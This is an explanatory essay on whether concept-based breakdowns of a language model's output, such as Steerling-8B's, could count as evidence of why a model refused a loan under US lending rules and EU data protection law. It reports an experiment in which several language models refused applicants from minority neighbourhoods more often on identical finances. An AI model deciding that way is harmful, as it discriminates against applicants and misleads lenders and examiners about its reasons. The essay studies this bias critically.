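# Can a concept-based breakdown of a language model's output serve as regulatory evidence of why it was produced?

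## Background: language model decisions and the concepts inside a model

A language model is a program that continues text, and a lender can use one to sort loan applications. In an invented example, a lender's model takes in the text of an application (income, debts, the sum requested, an address, a few lines about the applicant's job) and outputs the word "deny". The applicant asks why, and later so does an examiner from the agency that supervises the lender. At least one company now offers a language model built so that its users can answer with a list of ideas a person can recognise, such as debt or employment history, and the amount each added to the score of the word "deny". Such a list is a concept decomposition, and it is not obvious whether a regulator should accept it as evidence of why the model output "deny".

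The case is invented but plausible. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38% of lenders had adopted AI by 2024, and that 63% of those adopters relied on outside products for work such as document classification, underwriting and risk scoring. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so we can't tell from them how many lenders let a language model make decisions.

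Agarwal and colleagues also ran an experiment on four small open models. They took mortgage applications that real lenders had refused in five US states and had each model write "approve" or "deny" on one line and its reasons on the next, chosen from the nine standard codes that US lenders use to report refusals. They submitted each application twice, with the same finances but different neighbourhood figures. One version used figures for the applicant's own neighbourhood, where a minority group was concentrated, and the other used figures for a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood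 version.

So a language model can produce a refusal with reasons, and those reasons can change with a fact unrelated to the applicant's finances. The reasons are also output from the same model. To find out what produced the word "deny", one has to look at how the model produces any word.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. The model converts each token of the application into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which mix in information from the surrounding text. This produces another list of numbers for each position in the text, called the hidden state. The hidden state at the position where the answer belongs has to contain everything from the application that will affect the next token. In an ordinary model,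 nobody has assigned a meaning to any of the numbers in the hidden state.

The model then scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate. The raw score is the logit. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on a model called Steerling-8B, the logit of a token y is

ℓ(y) = h · W(y)

where h is the hidden state and W(y) is a list of weights, equally long, that belongs to the token y. Multiply each number in h by its matching weight, add up the products, and the total is the logit. Training fixes the weights, so when one application gets "deny" and another gets "approve", the difference lies in h.

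Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of "deny" divided by the probability of "approve" therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a high logit for "deny" means little without the logit for "approve".

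Finally, the software chooses a token. It can always take the most probable one, as Agarwal and colleagues had theirs do, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. It can also draw one at random according to the probabilities. A lender using random draws could refuse an application and then approve the same application the next day, even though the logits were identical.

The logit is a sum, so it can be split. If the hidden state were made up of named parts, each part would contribute a definite amount to the logit of "deny", but naming the parts is hard.

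### Building the concepts in

One way to get them is to train the model with the names from the start. Researchers tried versions of this for recognising faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and gave it its current name.

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two stages. The first stage turns the input, say an x-ray of a knee, into a short list of concept values, such as how bad the bone spurs are and how narrow the joint space is. The second stage turns that list into the prediction, here a grade for the severity of arthritis. The list is called a bottleneck because the input can affect the prediction only through it. Each training example must include the input, the right answer, and a label for every concept. After training, the model predicts the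 concept values itself, so the labels are no longer needed.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the typical error was 0.418 on a grade from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. It slightly reduced accuracy on the birds, where the best bottleneck model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

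Because of the bottleneck, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite that one value and rerun the second stage. In a simulation of this, correcting just two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels too little weight in training, the model's concept values matched their names less well, and putting in the correct values made the predictions slightly worse.

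In the loan example, a bottleneck would sit between the application and the word "deny", and the examiner could lower the model's value for debt and see whether the answer changed. Koh and colleagues caution that such an edit shows how the output depends on the model's own value for a concept, not what the concept causes in the world. Suppose, in their example, that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. The model can still make good use of swelling, and editing its swelling value will change the predicted grade, even though making a real knee swell would not cause arthritis. Similarly, editing the debt value would show how the lender's model uses that value, but not whether debt makes this applicant likely to default.

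The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which researchers look for concepts inside a finished model that was trained without concept labels. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier used to predict a concept from the hidden state. Koh and colleagues tried probes on their standard networks and recovered the concepts less accurately than their bottleneck models did. The typical error on the knees was 0.68 with probes and 0.53 with the bottleneck models, and the share of bird attributes predicted wrongly was 9% with probes and 3% with the bottleneck models.

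A larger problem than accuracy is that even a perfect probe for debt would show only that the hidden state contains information about debt, which the model might not use in scoring "deny". Madsen and colleagues base much of their case against post-hoc methods on this gap. They argue that ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, so there is no reason for its internal variables to match human ideas, and a method that assumes they do may find a pattern the model does not use. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) offers a demonstration from image recognition, in which fifteen methods for highlighting the "important" parts of a picture still produced plausible highlights after the last layer of a trained network was scrambled.

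Julius Adebayo is chief executive of Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, and a co-author of its technical report, so both of these criticisms of post-hoc methods come from people with a rival product. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an independent survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), is less critical of these methods. Some of them alter a component inside a finished model and observe the effect on the output. Gao and colleagues accept that this gives stronger evidence of how the model works locally, but object that the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of its overall behaviour. The two approaches seem less distinct than Guide Labs suggests, because researchers still need to check built-in concepts by intervening on the model, as some post-hoc methods already do.

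A bottleneck of ten concepts can capture much of what matters in grading knee arthritis, but a language model is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that might affect the next word of an arbitrary text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues proposed a workaround for generative models that keeps the labelled concepts, adds a second set of variables that the model learns without labels, and penalises overlap between the two sets during training. Steerling-8B takes a similar approach. According to its release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it has about 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 more that it learned on its own, and a residual for whatever the concepts don't capture.

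This design is no longer a strict bottleneck, since information can reach the output without passing through a variable named in advance. Gao and colleagues classify such designs as trading some of the match between explanation and computation for better performance. Named variables also have a weakness. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that, when the two stages train together, a concept value can carry information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present. Madsen and colleagues claim less than the phrase "inherently interpretable" might suggest. They promise sound answers to certain specified questions about an output, but say outright that they don't claim a person can understand the whole model.

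### What "why" can mean

The applicant and the examiner both used the word "why", which has several meanings. *Explanation from Specification* (2020), drawing on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, lists requests for causes, a justification, a purpose or a motive among them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of the social science literature, discusses Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?", and adds that why-questions usually imply a contrast. The applicant presumably wants to know why the model output "deny" *rather than* "approve". For a loan refusal, it helps to separate three questions.

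The accounting question is which quantities inside the model added up to the score in one run on one application. The answer is a sum, and a concept decomposition is one way to write that sum. Given the contrast between "deny" and "approve", the total to account for is arguably the gap between their logits rather than the logit of "deny" alone.

The what-if question is what would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) based a now standard form of explanation on this question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives a typical example: the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. An algorithm finds such statements by searching for an altered application, as close as possible to the real one, that gets a different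 answer, and it need not look inside the model. The examiner might prefer to test a different change, such as the same finances at a different address, which is essentially the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues ran. If a model has concept variables, one can change those variables instead of the application.

The justification question is whether the refusal was defensible. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the applicable rules, and an argument from these to the result, not a report of which neurons fired while the judge was deciding. Górski thinks a refused borrower should get the same kind of justification, and that weights and formulas don't provide it.

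Scholars disagree about what needs to be justified. Huang and Grote apply the word "justification" to the use of a model as a whole. Experts have to establish from the model's track record whether it is reliable and fair across everyone it will be used to judge, and no single decision can show this. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that a description of a model's rules won't reveal why the rules are what they are, which requires an account of how people developed the model. Górski wants reasons for the individual refusal. An examiner could reasonably ask for all of this, and a breakdown of one output covers at most a small part of it.

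A method may answer one of the three questions and leave the others open. Górski's examples of technical explanations include one that attributes 40% of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55, and another in which the applicant would have been approved at 50 or younger. If both are accurate, we know what weighed on the result and what would have reversed it, but neither fact makes the refusal defensible, and the applicant could use either to argue against it. Conversely, a lender might be able to defend a refusal based on the applicant's income and debts without knowing what went on inside the model.

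Measuring how much each concept contributed to an output is also different from predicting how the output would change if the input changed, and this difference is easier to miss. Raising the income figure in the application can change the hidden states at that point and after it, and any number of concept values with them. So the amount that an "income" concept contributed in the original run is not enough by itself to determine what effect a higher income would have had.

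### The claim made for regulated lending

When Guide Labs introduced itself in November 2024, with $9.3 million in seed funding, it argued that models trained only to predict text give explanations unrelated to how they reach their outputs. It wanted, among other things, to let a loan officer check whether a language model relies unfairly on protected attributes such as race or gender when it decides on loans. The announcement also mentioned models that analyse job candidates' résumés. The company returned to hiring in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), which presents an invitation-only chat product built on Steerling-8B. Plant and Guo ask it to describe a computer scientist and get a description of a man. After they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral. They conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support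 hiring. That conclusion seems to go well beyond the demonstration, which shows that suppressing a concept changed the wording of one paragraph. The demonstration involved no applicants, and a model can describe computer scientists in gender-neutral terms and still rank women lower.

The loan officer's check is a more serious proposal, and it combines several of the questions above. Whether the model relies on race is partly an accounting question and partly a what-if question. The fairness of that reliance is a question of justification, which no quantity inside the model will settle.

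Even the factual half is difficult, because race can affect a decision without being stated. The prompts that Agarwal and colleagues wrote indicated race only through the make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, and three of the four models treated applicants with identical finances differently because of it. Górski makes the same point about seemingly neutral data in credit scoring, citing a 2016 article that Adebayo wrote with Mikella Hurley. A loan officer who finds that the concept named "race" contributed nothing to "deny" has learned little unless there is also a way to rule out that race contributed through a concept with another name.

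## What United States lenders and banks must be able to explain

In the United States, the applicant and the examiner in the invented case would rely on different rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, gives the applicant a right to reasons. If the lender is a bank, the examiner works largely from supervisory guidance and wants to know whether the bank has tested its model and understands the model's limits. A concept decomposition could satisfy either the applicant or the examiner and be of little use to the other.

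### The reasons a lender owes an applicant

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. It also entitles applicants to a statement of reasons when a lender takes adverse action against them, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must either give the reasons in the adverse action notice or use the notice to tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B contains the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains it along with an official commentary.

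Under Regulation B's notice rules, 12 CFR 1002.9, a lender's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Presumably "our model output the word 'deny'" would be inadequate for the same reason. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

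A lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also has no duty to describe how or why a factor counted against anyone, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must list it, even if the applicant can't see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. So ECOA does not entitle a refused borrower to the kind of justification a judge would give, which is what Górski wants.

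The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on a 1976 Senate report and two appeals court decisions to explain why lenders must give reasons. Lenders who know they will have to give reasons should be less inclined to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reasons can try to improve their credit, or correct a mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. But an applicant trying to improve their credit needs to know what changes would lead to a different decision, and a label such as "length of residence" provides only a small part of that answer.

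### Whether a principal reason is a cause, a ranking or a comparison

The word "principal" implies a ranking of reasons by importance. The phrase "actually considered or scored" means a lender can't list a factor that its system ignored. Neither phrase specifies how to measure importance, but the commentary gives two methods for lenders that use a credit scoring system. In the simplest case, such a system awards points for facts in the application and adds them up.

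Both methods compare the refused applicant's score on each factor with an average, and the lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The lender can use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

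A small invented points system, separate from the language model, shows how much the choice of method can matter. The applicant needs 70 points to pass and has 45.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 18 | 30 | 32 |
| Income | 24 | 28 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 72 | 90 |

The applicant scored 12 points lower on debt than applicants who barely passed, 11 lower on length of residence and 4 lower on income. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 21 points on income, 14 on debt and 10 on length of residence. A lender giving two reasons would report debt and length of residence under the first method, and income and debt under the second. Two lenders with identical scoring systems could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

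Neither notice identifies a change that would have reversed the refusal. The applicant would have had 57 points with the debt score of those who barely passed, and 66 with the average income score of all applicants, both below 70.

Other parts of the commentary come closer to requiring lenders to state a cause. A lender that automatically refuses applicants because of a particular fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact. Other lenders score applications first and then have a loan officer review them. If the applicant failed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed and the officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band and the officer made the decision, the lender must draw reasons from both. So if the lender in the invented case uses its language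 model only to screen applications, and an officer refuses one that passed the screen, a breakdown of the model's output would be irrelevant to the reasons the lender must give.

A lender must generally give the applicant a ranked list of factors that its system actually used, and it usually ranks them by comparing the applicant with other applicants. It does not have to show that the decision would have changed if a listed factor had been different.

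This distinction hardly matters in a points system. The 12-point gap on debt is both how far the applicant is from the people who narrowly passed and how much the applicant would gain by matching their debt score. With a language model, the comparison and the what-if answer can differ. The CFPB's two methods assume a separate score for each factor, which an ordinary language model doesn't provide.

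A lender using a concept-constrained model can rank the model's concepts by how much each added to the logit of "deny". But this ranking doesn't show how the applicant differs from others. A concept such as "loan applications" might rank first because it adds a large amount to "deny" every time the model runs, including when it approves. The lender could instead calculate each concept's average contribution among applicants whom the model narrowly approved, and report the concepts with the largest gaps between this applicant's contribution and that average. That would resemble the commentary's first method, but it is unclear whether it would count as substantially similar.

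A lender that refuses credit using a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If a lender treated Steerling-8B's breakdown as its scoring system, and an unlabelled concept or the residual contributed most to "deny", the lender would have to disclose that factor but could not put it into words without further work.

The commentary also distinguishes explaining a score from explaining a decision. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing a loan to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. Listing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, which requires the lender's reasons for refusing the loan. The logit of "deny" is also a score, which software then turns into a decision. By analogy, an accurate explanation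 of the logit might still not fully explain the refusal.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed AI in lending in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies and officials who enforce consumer finance law. The 2022 circular dealt with lenders whose models are so complex that the lenders can't accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau concluded that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In effect, a lender can't lawfully rely on a model that leaves it unable to state accurate reasons.

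In an endnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB observed that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This limitation may matter less for Guide Labs, because the parts of a concept decomposition add up to the logit exactly. But the bureau's underlying concern was whether the stated reasons are accurate, and the names attached to the parts can be wrong even when the sum is exact.

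The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), states that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample notices when those reasons do not specifically and accurately describe why they refused credit. In one of the bureau's examples, repeated in a law firm's summary (BH Law PLLC, *CFPB Circular 2023-03*), "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if an AI model led to a refusal because of the applicant's profession.

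This example fits the invented case well because that application includes a few lines about the applicant's job. A concept that is broad enough to be recognisable may be too broad for a notice. If the breakdown showed a large contribution from a concept called "employment", for instance, the lender would need to know whether that meant the applicant's profession, length of time in the job or a gap between jobs.

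Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in its notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and lists both in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The confusion in secondary sources is understandable because the CFPB still hosts the full text of the 2022 circular without marking it as withdrawn, while its page for the 2023 circular now has only a note that the content is archived.

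The bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It now prefers to issue guidance only where guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back its enforcement, and it sees no strong reason for anyone to have relied on documents that were never binding. The bureau also complained that "in many instances" past guidance conflicted with the text of the law, though it did not direct that complaint at either of these circulars. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, therefore slightly overstates the point when it says in its library entry on the CFPB notice that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

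*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 that holds lenders using complex algorithms fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to mortgage lenders. The article appears to be the only source for this circular, and its description closely matches Circular 2022-03, including the point about "uninterpretable" models. New guidance of this kind would also seem inconsistent with the policy the CFPB announced in 2025. It seems most likely that the article refers to the 2022 circular by mistake, but the article alone can't settle this. Lenders would be unwise to cite the 2026 circular without a copy from the CFPB.

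The circulars interpreted a duty that still exists. ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary remain, and none of the commentary's rules on reasons has an exception for complicated models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), published almost a year after the withdrawal, treats specific and accurate reasons as a legal requirement for machine learning models and recommends that lenders check the reliability of an explanation technique in the setting where they use it. The CFPB did announce that it would give low priority to enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, but it noted that state attorneys general and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

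### Discrimination without a stated reason

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, including its provisions on discrimination. A law firm's summary, Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026), lists disparate impact liability, special purpose credit programs and deadlines for small business lending as the rule's subjects, but not the notice requirement. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Lawyers distinguish it from disparate treatment, where a lender treats someone differently because of a characteristic such as race.

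The rule is being challenged in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and three other organisations sued in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026). A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), which announced the second suit for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer describes the rule as eliminating or narrowing three longstanding protections.

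The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already stopped examining them for disparate impact, following an April 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability. In its bulletin, the OCC (2025) told examiners not to request or review even a bank's own analysis of its disparate impact risk. Examiners still look for disparate treatment, partly by analysing mortgage data.

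This matters for concept decompositions because the two kinds of claim call for different evidence. A disparate impact claim can start from refusal rates, without any knowledge of the model's internals. A disparate treatment claim depends on whether the lender treated someone differently because of race, so a lender may well want to present a breakdown in which the concept "race" contributed nothing to "deny". As federal agencies retreat from disparate impact, such a breakdown could matter more, even though it doesn't rule out proxies for race.

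According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending. Employment history, for example, would look harmless in a concept-based breakdown. The paired applications that Agarwal and colleagues used come closer to testing for disparate treatment than a table of contributions from a single run does.

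### What supervisors expect of a bank's models

The examiner's questions come from a different tradition, model risk management, which aims to stop banks from losing money or making bad decisions because they trusted a faulty model. From 2011, the main guidance was the supervisory letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

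The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules.

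For the models the guidance covers, the main activity is validation, in which a bank checks whether a model works as expected and where it becomes unreliable. Banks usually do this before first using a model, and they should be more thorough when the model is complex or a lot of business depends on it. Validation includes assessing the model's design and assumptions, which the agencies call conceptual soundness. It also includes comparing the model's outputs with what later happened and continuing to monitor the model as customers and markets change. For instance, a lender with a model that predicts defaults would compare its predictions with actual defaults and investigate if the gap grew.

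The agencies mention interpretability once, under conceptual soundness. They accept that it may not be practical to evaluate the theory behind some models, and suggest "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models as alternatives. A concept-based breakdown could plausibly be such a measure, but it would then be evidence about whether the model's design is sound. Establishing that requires many cases, including some where the breakdown might fail, so even a clear breakdown for one refused applicant would add very little.

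The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Someone would have to try to show that the concept breakdown was misleading, for instance by changing the application and checking whether the contributions changed as the concepts' names suggest. A bank that only kept a record of the contributions would not be providing effective challenge.

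All of this is still necessary when a bank buys a model from a vendor. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. The bank can have outsiders validate the model, and it should document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its business. Guide Labs' technical report on Steerling-8B would help, but a bank would also need people with no stake in the product to test it on the kind of applications the bank handles.

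### Language models outside the guidance

All of this applies to a language model only by analogy. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies describe generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) as novel and rapidly evolving, and say that "they are not within the scope of this guidance". Other AI models remain covered. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

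A bank that refuses loans with a conventional statistical model has a detailed description of good validation to follow, but a bank that uses a language model for the same job has much less to go on, even though language models are harder to understand. It is also unclear which models the guidance covers, because it does not define generative AI. A bank might argue that a language model restricted to "approve" and "deny" is working as a classifier and is therefore covered. But Steerling-8B is built to generate text, so the more natural reading is that the guidance does not cover it.

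The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomes the removal of rules that suited language models poorly, but objects that the agencies didn't replace them. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they monitor, test and challenge generative AI. That seems right, because the legal duties behind such questions haven't changed.

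In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request would invite comments from banks and the public but would not create any rule. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners only, whose title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. It covers credit decisions, among other uses. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. However, Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks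 typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors a bank might consider when it judges how risky a use of AI is, along with the consequences of a decision and how easily the bank can reverse it. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive". A bank's legal obligations stay the same, though the OCC recognises that a complex and opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation. The examiner in the invented case could therefore ask the bank how it arrives at the reasons in its notices, but would find no standard in the framework for judging a concept decomposition.

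Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework is too weak. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), it objects that the OCC did not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Applicants already have a right to reasons under ECOA, so the demand for explanations adds less than it seems to. The call for audits is more important, because an applicant who receives a notice listing "debt" and "length of residence" cannot check whether those factors led to the decision.

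The commentary, the 2022 circular and SR 26-2 neither approve nor rule out concept-level evidence. The closest guidance is the 2022 endnote on validating post-hoc explanations, but it has been withdrawn and concerned a different technique. A supervisor may have taken a position while examining a particular bank, but examination findings are normally confidential. A lender that offered a concept decomposition today would have to argue that its reasons meet the general standard of accuracy, and it would need evidence that both the concept names and the arithmetic are accurate.

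## What European law requires as an explanation

In the European Union, a refused applicant can ask for more than the specific, principal reasons that Regulation B requires. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, clarified what a company must disclose under that phrase when it decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

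### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The assessment found that CK was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in Austria's Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

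Dun & Bradstreet told CK little about how it had scored her, beyond saying that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, which included a score, also seemed to be wrong, because it showed very good credit standing while the operator had refused her for poor credit standing. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna declined to enforce the decision because it thought the company had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to decide exactly what information Dun & Bradstreet must give her.

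The Vienna court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK receive at least the personal data that went into her score, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that the company give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. With the formula and the values, CK could have recalculated the score herself. A concept decomposition similarly gives a set of amounts that add up to a score.

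The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much detail the GDPR requires for information to be "meaningful", whether the person must learn enough to contest the decision, and whether she must be able to verify what the company tells her. It also asked what should happen when a full answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. One question listed the minimum information CK might be owed, including how much each input variable influenced the rating, which comes close to describing a concept decomposition. The Court did not adopt the list or rule out any item on it.

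### Why the algorithm is not an explanation

The Court of Justice first compared translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevance in the Romanian, and importance in the Spanish and Polish. In the English and German versions, it can suggest that the information is both easy to understand and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It read "logic" broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

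The Court gave most weight to the purpose of the information. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision usually have the right to obtain human intervention, to give their own view, and to contest the decision. They can't make full use of these rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case.

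An explanation can therefore fail by being too detailed. The GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and the Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. Suppose the lender in the invented case sent the applicant the hidden state and the weights for "deny". The applicant could recalculate the logit and still not know what to dispute. A table of thousands of concept contributions would probably fail for the same reason, though a short list of the largest might pass. A lender must still explain its decision even if its model is complicated.

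The Court gave one example of what might be enough. For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, it said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That would be a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The Court left the choice to the Vienna court, so counterfactuals are optional. A concept decomposition doesn't provide a counterfactual, because producing one requires the lender to change the application and run the model again.

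The judgment also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment, which requires an explanation of the procedure as well as the data. Either version is somewhat difficult for a concept-based explanation to satisfy, because "debt", as a concept inside a model, is not a piece of personal data. The applicant would need to know which facts in the application the model used, such as a car loan or a missed payment, and a contribution from "debt" doesn't identify them.

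### Accuracy and trade secrets

CK's main difficulty was that the explanation didn't match the refusal. The Court of Justice divided this into separate issues. She could check whether the company held correct facts about her under her general right to see her personal data. If the company had never shown her the profile it actually produced for the phone operator, she was entitled to see that too. If that profile differed from the result she received, the company had to explain the procedure and principles behind that profile.

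The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" seems to exclude explanations of a substitute calculation. A lender might, for example, explain a refusal using a simpler model that usually agrees with its language model, or decompose a second run with a slightly different prompt. Neither explanation would describe the procedure applied to the applicant, though it could be clear and persuasive.

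Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an answer contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law can't fix the outcome of a case-by-case assessment in advance. It did not endorse the expert's proposal to show CK a year of scores so that she could check everything herself.

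So a lender couldn't refuse to explain a decision merely because its vendor's concepts or weights are secret. The authority can also demand all the information it needs for its work. A full concept decomposition may be more useful to the authority than to an applicant, since the authority can employ specialists and ask for further tests. Austria's authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), quickly followed up the ruling with a March 2025 circular to the trade association for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring.

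### Which refusals the GDPR covers

The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) is linked to Article 22, which generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Companies may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the GDPR tightly limits the use of sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin.

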